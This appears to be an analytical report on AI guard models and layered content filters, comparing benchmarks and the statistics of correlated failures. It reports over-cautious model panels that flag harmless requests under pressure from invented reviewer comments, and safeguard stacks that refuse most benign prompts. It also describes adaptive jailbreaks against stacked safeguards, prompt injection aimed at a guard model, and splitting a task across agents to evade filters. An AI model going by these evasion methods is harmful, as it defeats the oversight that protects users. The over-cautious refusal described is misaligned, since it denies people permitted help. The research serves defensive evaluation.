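| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Llama 4 | 82.5 | 70.8 | – |
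| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | Gemma 2 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 0.085 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Mistral | 88.0 | 82.4 | – |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | Qwen2.5 | 89.4 | 69.3 | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Qwen3 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 0.426 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | GLiNER2 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 0.026 |

ShieldGemma is faster than the much smaller Qwen3Guard because it outputs a single-word verdict. GLiGuard is faster still and can process 133 texts a second in small batches, compared with Qwen3Guard's eight.

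GLiGuard's second place on answers depends on one test set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and WildGuard 64.2. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) report 92.7 for WildGuard on a test set of the same name, so the two teams may have used different samples. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard's average on answers falls to 82.1, while WildGuard's rises to 88.5 and Qwen3Guard's to 88.6. GLiGuard's speed advantage is much clearer than its accuracy on answers.

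### Can an operator adjust the strictness?

A guard model usually learns one boundary between safe and unsafe, but platforms want different ones. For example, X allows consensual adult content if users label it, while some Reddit communities require posts to suit a general audience. Changing the guard model's probability threshold helps only partly, because the model can assign a high probability to even a mild insult if it is clearly an insult.

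FlexGuard instead gives each text a severity score from 0 to 100. Ding and colleagues suggest flagging texts that score at least 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. An operator with labelled examples can choose a more precise threshold.

Most public datasets label text only as safe or unsafe, so the team had Doubao, a language model from ByteDance, score the training examples under written guidelines. They then rescaled the scores to match the datasets' labels, from 0 to 40 for safe examples and from 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A raw score of 70 became 28 if the text was labelled safe and 82 if it was labelled unsafe. The team trained FlexGuard, which builds on Qwen3-8B, to explain and predict these scores. Further training rewarded it for choosing the right category and getting close to the target score.

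To test it, the team had people check and correct severity grades for 4,000 items, half of them harmless. The strict standard counts everything above harmless as a violation, while the loose one counts only the top two of five grades. The table gives F1 scores on prompts. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and FlexGuard used thresholds tuned for each standard, and GPT-5 received written instructions.

| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
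|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

FlexGuard had an advantage here because it was trained with the same severity guidelines that defined the test. On public test sets labelled by other people, its lead mostly disappeared. It averaged 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in its looser setting, and 88.3 on answers, against Qwen3Guard's 87.6. It is therefore most useful to an operator whose idea of severity resembles the guidelines. All these tests were in English.

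### Rules in the operator's own words

A severity score can't express a rule such as "help students with essays, but don't write essays for them". In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reads a policy written by the operator each time it checks a text. It returns a label, and the operator can also read its reasoning. The tutoring company could change the rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, calls this approach "bring-your-own-policy". There is no default policy, so an operator has to write one before using the model as a filter.

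The gpt-oss-safeguard model comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to its model card, as quoted by TechInformed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle kinds of harm, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

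OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies to a text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The 120b model was correct on 46.3% of the texts and the 20b model on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model for the same job. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 did slightly better than both gpt-oss-safeguard models.

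OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform publishes. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content Safety Reasoner checks, and runs some of those checks in the background so that users don't have to wait. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can include invented material or rules that aren't in the policy, so it needs to be read with care.

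A longer policy is harder to apply, especially if its rules affect one another. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the average to 29. The third had about 33 rules, written in the vocabulary of an invented policy system that the models could not have seen in training. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

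| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |

This standard is demanding because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only about 37% of conversations. A filter that only has to block or allow a message doesn't need the complete list. But the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard often fails to determine how exceptions affect other rules.

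It did much better when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it. This could mean 29 checks on one conversation, so the method would suit a small queue of reported posts better than live chat. An operator can also simplify the policy. The tutoring company, for example, could replace a ban on essays and an exception ten rules later with one rule for when the chatbot may edit a draft.

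Even with separate rules, models made errors when they matched keywords instead of meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot as endorsing a forbidden claim when the chatbot had only quoted or rejected it. Moderation APIs make a similar mistake with counter-speech, so a written policy doesn't necessarily solve that problem.

### LionGuard 2: a filter for Singapore

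People in Singapore often speak Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A general filter may not recognise the slang or may misjudge a sentence that changes language halfway through. GovTech, the government's technology agency, built LionGuard 2 to filter this kind of text. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The filter first sends the message to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network with 0.85 million parameters turns these into an overall verdict and scores for six categories of harm. Some categories have two levels, such as hateful content, where the first level is discriminatory remarks and the second is hate speech. Anything that reaches the second level has also reached the first, so the network is designed never to give the second level a higher probability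 than the first.

This small network takes up 3.2 megabytes, and GovTech can retrain it on an ordinary processor in under two minutes. In an early experiment, adapting Llama Guard 3 to Singlish took 16 hours on an expensive graphics processor. The adapted model scored four points higher on one Singlish test and about one point lower on another, which hardly justified the extra time and expense.

The training set has only 26,207 texts, and about 78% of them come from Singaporean forums. GPT-4o mini rewrote some comments as requests to a chatbot. Its instructions gave the example of turning "your advice is garbage" into "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?" Six people and six language models labelled a sample, and the team chose the three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that agreed best with the people. These three then labelled the whole collection, and the team discarded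 texts on which the models disagreed.

Performance depended mostly on local training examples. The same design reached an average F1 of 80.3 when the team trained it only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 with only public English datasets, and 81.5 with both. Machine translation did not work as a substitute. Adding Malay and Tamil translations to the Singlish examples cut the F1 score on one Tamil test from 50.9 to 23.1, perhaps because the translations lost the offensive meaning.

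On RabakBench, a test of Singaporean content, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored 64.0. In Tamil the scores were 66.6 and 7.4. LionGuard 2 also led in Chinese and Malay. Its scores in those two languages were 78.4 and 87.8, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. Adding random misspellings and punctuation to the Singlish texts lowered LionGuard 2's score by 1.5 points and the OpenAI endpoint's by nearly 12.

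The size of the gap is less certain than the table of results suggests. The four people who built LionGuard 2 also created RabakBench, and they used the same harm categories for both. They applied a threshold of 0.5 to every filter, but OpenAI's own cut-off appears to be lower for at least hate speech, so a different threshold might have improved its endpoint's score. Google's Model Armor and Llama Guard 4 both beat LionGuard 2 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, scoring about 73, and OpenAI's endpoint beat it on OpenAI's English test set by 77.1 to 70.5.

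Tasawong and colleagues' test avoids the threshold problem because it uses AUPRC. On prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, OpenAI's endpoint averaged 72.3 out of 100 and LionGuard 2 averaged 70.2. GovTech didn't design LionGuard 2 for five of those languages, including Thai and Vietnamese, so the result doesn't contradict its strength in Singlish. But an agency in Bangkok would have no reason to choose it over OpenAI's endpoint. Llama Guard 3 did better than either, averaging 80.2.

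The same test suggests that instructions alone can't adapt a general model to local norms. Tasawong and colleagues told three language models to consider the relevant country's norms when judging requests about cultural taboos. In the regional languages, the instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and a large Llama model's by 2.7.

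LionGuard 2 is a local alternative to OpenAI's rules, but it is a central filter for Singapore's government agencies. GovTech runs it as part of AI Guardian, its platform for testing and protecting government AI systems (GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?*). Agencies can use it through Sentinel, an internal moderation API with adjustable thresholds. They can also use approved commercial language models with Sentinel's filters already built in, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*.

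The standard version also depends on OpenAI. It sends every message outside GovTech's own classifier to OpenAI's embedding model, and a change to that model could force GovTech to retrain the classifier. A lighter version uses EmbeddingGemma, which Google has released for download, so an operator can run the whole filter on its own machines.

### Filters that communities and users choose

On the social network Bluesky, groups can run their own labelling services, which attach labels such as "spam" to posts and accounts. Users who subscribe to a service choose whether the app hides posts with a given label, covers them with a warning or shows them normally. The posts stay on the network, and nothing changes for people who don't subscribe. Bluesky's own moderation service always applies in its official app, so users of that app can add to the company's filter but can't replace it.

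The fediverse decentralises more of the system. It consists of separately run servers that exchange posts. Many of these servers run software called Mastodon. Each server's administrators write its rules and can remove posts, limit how widely another server's posts appear or block that server. Users who dislike the rules can move to another server or start their own.

Protection then depends on where someone has an account. Suppose a user on one server harasses someone on a second. The second server's administrator can block the first server, but people on a third will still see the abuse until their own administrator acts. Three active moderators may respond within minutes, while a volunteer running a server alone may not respond until the next day.

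Personal filters also work much better for some harms than for others. If someone doesn't want to see violent pictures, a label that hides them solves most of the problem. If a stranger publishes someone's home address, hiding the post from the victim gives them almost no protection, because the danger comes from other people reading it. To protect the victim, someone with power over the post has to remove it.

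Separate moderators may also repeat one another's work. If a spam account reaches 1,000 servers and each administrator takes 30 seconds to check and block it, they spend more than eight hours in total. They can save time by importing a shared blocklist, but whoever maintains the list then makes decisions for all of them, and any mistakes affect every server that uses it.

People can choose between communities, but members of the same server may still disagree about what is harmful and what its rules should be. Letting each user choose their own filter settings fits those differences better, but it gives users more decisions to make, and many will probably keep the defaults.

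Moderation systems also differ in what they let people choose. Twitch's streamers could adjust AutoMod's settings but not its classifier, whereas a Bluesky labelling service can use different software or human reviewers. The service could also give its rules to a model like gpt-oss-safeguard and have volunteers read only the difficult cases. Its operators would still have to pay to run the model and check whether it applied the rules correctly.

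### Networks in which every model screens its own traffic

A company might connect three AI models to handle customer emails, so that one reads the email, another searches the company's records and the third writes a reply. In a decentralised design, each model has a filter on what it receives and sends, with rules set by whoever runs that model. If one filter fails, the others still run. Microsoft's Foundry supports part of this design by letting a developer give an agent its own guardrail.

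Each filter checks only part of the traffic, so an attacker could split a task among the three models, as a user can split one across several conversations. The filters would have to share records to detect this, which would bring back some of the privacy problems of a central service.

A filter that checks outputs can still miss a harmful answer when the prompt looks harmless. When Tasawong and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on safe prompts paired with harmful answers, it misclassified more than 99% of the pairs, often judging both parts safe. This weakness could be serious in a network of models, where a later model may receive an ordinary instruction that an earlier model wrote in response to a harmful request.

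Models can also check one another's work. While building SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues had one language model write each policy and three others decide by majority vote which rules the conversation broke. Each checker had to cite evidence. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the result more than 90% of the time. This shows that models can be useful reviewers when they have enough time and nobody is trying to deceive them, but neither may be true when they filter live messages.

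A language model that checks messages may also follow instructions hidden in them. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, with user messages that tried to make it say "access granted" against its instructions. These attempts failed in 72.8% of tests on the larger version and 51.2% on the smaller. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the model as a chatbot, and judging a text is a different task, so the results don't measure how often the model would fail as a moderation filter. They are still a good reason to test a filter with messages that try to give it instructions.

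More checks also take more time. If a request passes through three models in turn, with a check before and after each, it goes through six checks. Based on the times for short texts above, these would take about 2.6 seconds with Qwen3Guard and 0.16 seconds with GLiGuard. Longer texts would take longer. Whether the extra checks catch much more depends on how often the filters make different mistakes.

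### Who maintains the filters, and who can remove them?

An operator that controls its own filter can leave it out of date. GovTech's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed 236 downloads of LionGuard 2 and 3 of version 2.1. The newer version may not have been available for long, but GovTech can't make people who have the old one replace it.

A newer model isn't always better, either. On prompts in Tasawong and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 averaged 72.5, almost eight points below Llama Guard 3. An operator in Southeast Asia that installed the newer model without testing it might have ended up with a worse filter. Every operator therefore needs its own labelled examples and someone to run the comparison. It also has to pay the computing costs that a shared service would spread among its customers.

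Operators can also remove a guard model. A downloaded model returns a verdict, but nothing forces an application to act on it. An operator might switch the filter off because users complain about false alarms, it costs too much, or the operator wants to publish the harmful content. A provider can prevent this by building the filter into its own model service, but not for models that people run on their own machines.

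Whoever controls the rules can also use them for censorship, and Ding and colleagues warn that FlexGuard could be misused this way. A government could write a policy against criticism of its leaders and have a guard model apply it at little cost, without asking a vendor to change anything.

### How many of these filters are really independent?

Most of the guard models listed in *TRACE* build on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, so filters with different owners can start from the same model. For example, Nvidia's NemotronGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 both come from Llama 3.1.

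These filters are also connected through their training data. FlexGuard, GLiGuard and LionGuard 2 have very different designs, but all three were trained partly on examples collected for WildGuard. The labels also come from a small group of companies. GLiGuard's developers used GPT-4.1 to label harm categories and jailbreaks, and Choi and colleagues report that the HarmBench classifier was trained on GPT-4's labels. LionGuard 2's labels required agreement between models from three companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them, but an error shared by all three models would still have entered the training data.

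Some of the shared tools have the same origins as the centralised APIs. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that helped OpenAI develop gpt-oss-safeguard and its instructions for writing policies (Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*). ROOST's free software may lead many small platforms to make similar moderation choices.

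Two filters with a common origin don't necessarily make the same mistakes, since further training can change a model considerably. An operator that wants a second filter to catch what the first misses should still find out which model each one builds on, where its training examples came from and who labelled them. It should then run both filters on the same messages and count how many harmful ones get past both.

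## Do several filters protect better than one?

Two filters protect better than one if each catches harmful messages that the other misses. The gain depends on how often they miss the same messages and on what the application does when they disagree. It also depends on whether a message must pass every filter or the sender can look for an application whose filter lets it through.

### Passing every filter

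Suppose the tutoring company adds a second filter and blocks any message that either filter flags. A harmful message reaches the chatbot only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same messages.

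If each filter misses 20% of harmful messages and ρ is 0, 4% get past both. If ρ is 0.6, the second term adds 0.6 × 0.16, or 9.6 percentage points, and 13.6% get past both. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the first filter lets through 200. A correlated second filter still stops 64 of those, leaving 136, but the company might have expected it to stop 160, as an independent filter would, leaving 40.

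The company can also use the formula to calculate ρ from test results. If it runs both filters on 1,000 messages known to be harmful and 88 get past both, ρ is (0.088 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.3.

### Any flag, or a majority?

Blocking a message when any filter flags it catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. The table shows the alternatives for three independent filters that each miss 20% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones.

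| Rule | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 20% | 2% |
| Block if any of the three flags | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Block if at least two flag | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| Block only if all three flag | 48.8% | 0.0008% |

In a million messages of which 0.5% are harmful, blocking every message that any filter flags would miss 40 harmful messages and block about 58,500 harmless ones. Blocking only what a majority of filters flag would miss 520 and block about 1,200. The majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single filter. Acting on any one filter's flag is easier to justify if the flag only sends the message to a human reviewer.

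A cascade combines filters using less computing power. In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic, a small classifier checks everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which decides what to block. A false flag from the small classifier uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the team could set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The cascade can't catch more than the large classifier would alone. Suppose the small classifier misses 2% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the large one misses 20% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses 21.6% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless ones.

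Real voters' errors are less independent than those in the table. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six downloadable language models to label items from six safety datasets. On average, each model wrongly flagged 36.4% of the harmless items. A majority vote, which needed at least four of the six, wrongly flagged 21.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have wrongly flagged only 8.6%, so shared mistakes removed nearly half of the expected improvement.

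A message shown to all the voters can do much more damage. Hu and Qu had six models judge each item again after reading comments from six invented reviewers. When the reviewers abstained, the models' majority vote wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items. When the reviewers all called the harmless items unsafe, the majority vote flagged every item. All six models had first judged "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe, then changed their verdict to unsafe.

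In the three datasets where Hu and Qu tested comments urging each verdict, models switched to "unsafe" about 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time. The panel therefore became far too cautious without missing much more harm. The models were fairly small, and the results for commercial models varied widely. Even so, an operator that uses a vote should collect each model's verdict before showing that model any other verdict or a shared summary.

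### When the sender can choose the door

Sometimes a message only has to pass one of several filters. If one website blocks a post, its author can try another, and if one chatbot refuses a request, the user can ask a different one. Using different filters across applications can therefore make it easier to find one that lets the message through.

Suppose 100 applications use 100 independent filters, each of which misses 10% of harmful messages. The chance that at least one filter lets a given harmful message through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. If all 100 applications share one filter with the same miss rate, the chance is 10%, but a message that gets through one application gets through all of them. The table shows the intermediate cases, in which groups of applications share a filter.

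| Different filters among the 100 applications | At least one lets the message through | All let it through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 99.997% | Practically never |

Some harms can occur if just one application fails to block them. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one chatbot to provide them, and someone who wants to publish a stranger's home address can do so on a single website. For these harms, a shared filter is safer than 100 independent filters of the same quality, but only if every application uses it, because an application with no filter blocks nothing.

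Other harms depend on content getting through in many places. A false message that polling stations have closed, for example, does the most damage if people see it wherever they look. If 100 services use independent filters, the message gets through on about ten of them on average, and the chance of it getting through on 25 or more is less than one in 10,000. If they all share one filter, it has a 10% chance of getting through on all 100.

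A spammer can get through to ten websites on average in both cases. If the spammer does the same damage on each website, independent filters make the total damage more predictable but don't reduce its average. They reduce the average only when reaching most websites at once is worse than reaching the same number a few at a time. Independent filters also help people whose harmless posts a filter wrongly flags, since another website may accept those posts.

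These calculations assume that the message stays the same. A sender who rewords it until it passes a shared filter can use that wording everywhere that filter is used. With independent filters, the sender would have to reword the message again for some of them, but may need to get past only one.

A network of AI models can contain both arrangements. An instruction that has to travel through three models in a row must pass all their filters, so independent errors help the defender. They help an attacker who can send the instruction to any of the three models and needs only one to act on it.

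### Why do separately built filters fail together?

Engineers have studied this question for decades, because aircraft and power stations also rely on backups. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained that this could happen because some inputs are hard for everyone.

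The same is probably true of moderation. Suppose half of all harmful messages are plain insults and half are coded ones. Two filters each miss 5% of the plain insults and 35% of the coded ones, or 20% overall, and their errors are independent within each group. Both filters then miss 0.25% of the plain insults and 12.25% of the coded ones, or 6.25% of all harmful messages, compared with 4% if their errors were independent across all harmful messages. This can happen even if the filters share no code, data or developers.

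Many guard models share training data, which can make their errors even more correlated. Ghanem warns that when AI models build and test software, using models from different vendors is only weak evidence that their errors will differ. The same applies to filters.

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent voters they are worth:

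n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten models that compared pairs of chatbot answers, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which were worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

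Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.206 is worth fewer than five independent voters, however large it is. Choosing different models helps a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two models that differed only in the random starting point of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

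More capable models may make the problem worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025) compared the answers of 130 downloadable models to multiple-choice questions. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or the same underlying model.

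Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so Goel and colleagues adjusted for this. When a filter has only two possible answers and the operator ignores its probabilities, their measure becomes

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two filters are each right on 90% of items and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of items, more than five times the expected share. An operator that looked only at the 91% agreement might take it as a sign that both filters were reliable.

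Goel and colleagues also found that models grade similar models more generously. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. A guard model might be similarly lenient towards a chatbot built on the same underlying model, though the study tested factual questions, not harmful content.

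An operator may want to predict shared mistakes before testing for them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this with a file-compression program. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed each pair of models' answers separately and together. If compressing the answers together saves a lot of space, the two models share many patterns. They also scrambled the order of the characters and adjusted for the similarity that remained, so the final measure reflected how each model arranged its text and not just which characters it used.

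Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer mistakes on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared mistakes than chance, the average fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the most different fifth. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect by themselves, with corresponding averages of 0.141 and 0.139. Two models can therefore give answers that are quite different in meaning and still fail on the same questions.

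The relationship was weak, though, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after accounting for accuracy and meaning. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than would be expected by chance. The method also needs long samples of text, which a moderation API doesn't produce.

### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker

The studies of shared mistakes used ordinary test questions, but an attacker can look for weaknesses that several filters have in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. One was a guard model, two were probes that read the chatbot's internal activations, and two looked for unusual text. Another added an instruction encouraging refusals, and the last ran the chatbot on several altered copies of the prompt and chose an answer by majority.

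The team ran adaptive attacks with 100 harmful requests, first against each safeguard alone and then against the complete stack, and repeated the whole test three times. The predicted figures in the table count only the requests that got past every safeguard in the individual tests.

| Safeguards in use | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – |
| Guard model alone | 3% | – |
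| Best of the other six alone | 65% | – |
| Six without the guard model | 57% | 47% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection, and the difference between 2% and 3% is too small to show that the other six safeguards added any. Without the guard model, the stack did somewhat better than its best single safeguard but worse than predicted from the separate tests. The team also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

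Multiplying the six success rates gives a predicted attack success rate of about 14%. This is much too low because 26% of the attacks failed even with no protection, and multiplying counts those failures six times.

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two safeguards will seem to fail together to some extent. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore needed a baseline for judging whether two safeguards shared a weakness. They ran the attack several times with no safeguard and found an average correlation of 0.620 between two runs. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, which itself varied by 0.094 depending on which runs they compared.

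The test therefore couldn't distinguish any pair of safeguards from two attacks on an unprotected chatbot, so the shared failures can't be attributed to a particular combination of safeguards. This doesn't mean that the safeguards were independent, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say that they weren't. The difficulty of the requests accounted for about 71% of the average correlation between these pairs.

These correlations can't be used directly in the formula for two filters, because the formula applies to filters that check the same message and the attacker used different prompts against each safeguard. When the team ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts, four left at least 770 of the chatbot's answers unchanged. Two safeguards had perfectly correlated errors, but only because neither blocked anything.

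A high block rate can also overstate how much protection a filter adds. On a second chatbot, Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those attacks would have failed anyway. To measure what a filter adds, an operator needs to know how many attacks would have succeeded without it.

### How many harmless requests does a stack refuse?

Using all seven safeguards together made Vicuna far less useful. On 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, the chatbot refused 8% with no safeguards, between 8% and 39% with one, and 83% with all seven. The seven single-safeguard versions between them refused only 60% of the requests. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, Vicuna with all seven safeguards answered only two.

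The safeguards often refused the same requests and missed the same ones, which should have kept this figure down. If they had refused requests independently, the separate tests would have predicted 81%, not 60%. But the stack also refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards. The added instruction and the altered copies both change how the chatbot responds, which can also affect the safeguards that read its activations.

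Two moderation APIs that only score a student's message can't change each other's results, so the tutoring company could work out their combined false flags by testing each one separately on the same messages. If a safeguard rewrites prompts or changes answers, the company has to test the whole system.

The guard model's strong result also depended on the attack. Against a second adaptive attack that used about a thirtieth of the search effort, its failure rate rose from 3% to 19%, while the other six safeguards and the unprotected chatbot let through fewer attacks than before. An operator that had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how well its most important filter worked.

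Both chatbots in the study date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Llama 2 was much harder to attack. None of 300 attacks got past all seven safeguards, but the complete stack refused every harmless request, and Llama 2 had already refused half of the first set without any safeguards. The study also left out attacks spread over several messages. It is stronger evidence that operators should test the complete stack by attacking it than that stacks in general don't work.

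### Choosing voters that make different mistakes

Some teams have deliberately combined the votes of models that make different mistakes. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four parts of a competition to detect harmful German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. The four parts covered calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and criminal defamation.

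For each task, the result was the majority vote of nine models, in three groups of three. Models in the same group shared an underlying model, training method and choice of categories, and differed only in the part of the training data they learned from. The groups differed in their underlying model or training method. The team favoured groups that scored well and badly on different parts of the data, since that suggested they made different errors.

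In the task on attacks against the democratic order, one group of models was trained only on tweets that broke or tested the rules, so it could never vote that a tweet was unremarkable. The other six models could outvote this group whenever at least five of them agreed. Its votes therefore affected the result only for difficult tweets, where the others were split.

The third group seemed to help. In tests on the training data, removing it lowered the score by 2.3 points out of 100 for calls to action, 3.6 for defamation, 5.7 for violence and 8.3 for attacks on the democratic order. Some of that loss came from having fewer models voting. The nine-model systems beat the team's versions with six and twelve models, so a larger vote wasn't always better.

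The voters' agreement ranged from 0.142 for attacks on the democratic order to 0.825 for calls to action, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low agreement doesn't mean the voters' errors were independent, because the group that could never call a tweet unremarkable was bound to disagree with the others often, whether or not its votes were useful.

Choosing voters by their results on training data also failed in one task. For violence, the combination with the best internal score, 66.3, scored only 51.1 on the hidden test, while the winner scored 57.2 internally and 54.8 on the test. Steigerwald and colleagues ran no significance tests, and a system built for one German network may not work elsewhere. The team also had to train 469 models to choose from. Running nine voters one after another took about 6 to 13 seconds per tweet, which is too slow for live chat.

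Adding a different kind of filter may take less compute than other ways of getting filters that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe picked up signals that a separate text classifier missed, so combining the two could work better than either alone.

But adding a probe doesn't guarantee better protection. The better of the two probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the adaptive attacks. Their attacker could check every prompt against the probe before using it, whereas Anthropic's paid testers could only attack the finished chatbot. The probes, models and attacks also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that an operator should keep a filter's scores private if it wants that filter to catch what others miss.

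Before paying for a second filter, an operator can measure what it would add. Suppose the existing filter misses 200 of 1,000 harmful test messages, and the second filter catches 64 of those 200 but also flags an extra 1.5% of harmless messages. In a million messages of which 0.5% are harmful, the second filter would catch 320 more harmful ones and wrongly flag about 14,900 more harmless ones, or 47 false flags for each extra catch. The operator could then lower the existing filter's threshold until it caught 320 more harmful messages on its own. If that added fewer than 14,900 false flags, the second filter wouldn't be worth buying.
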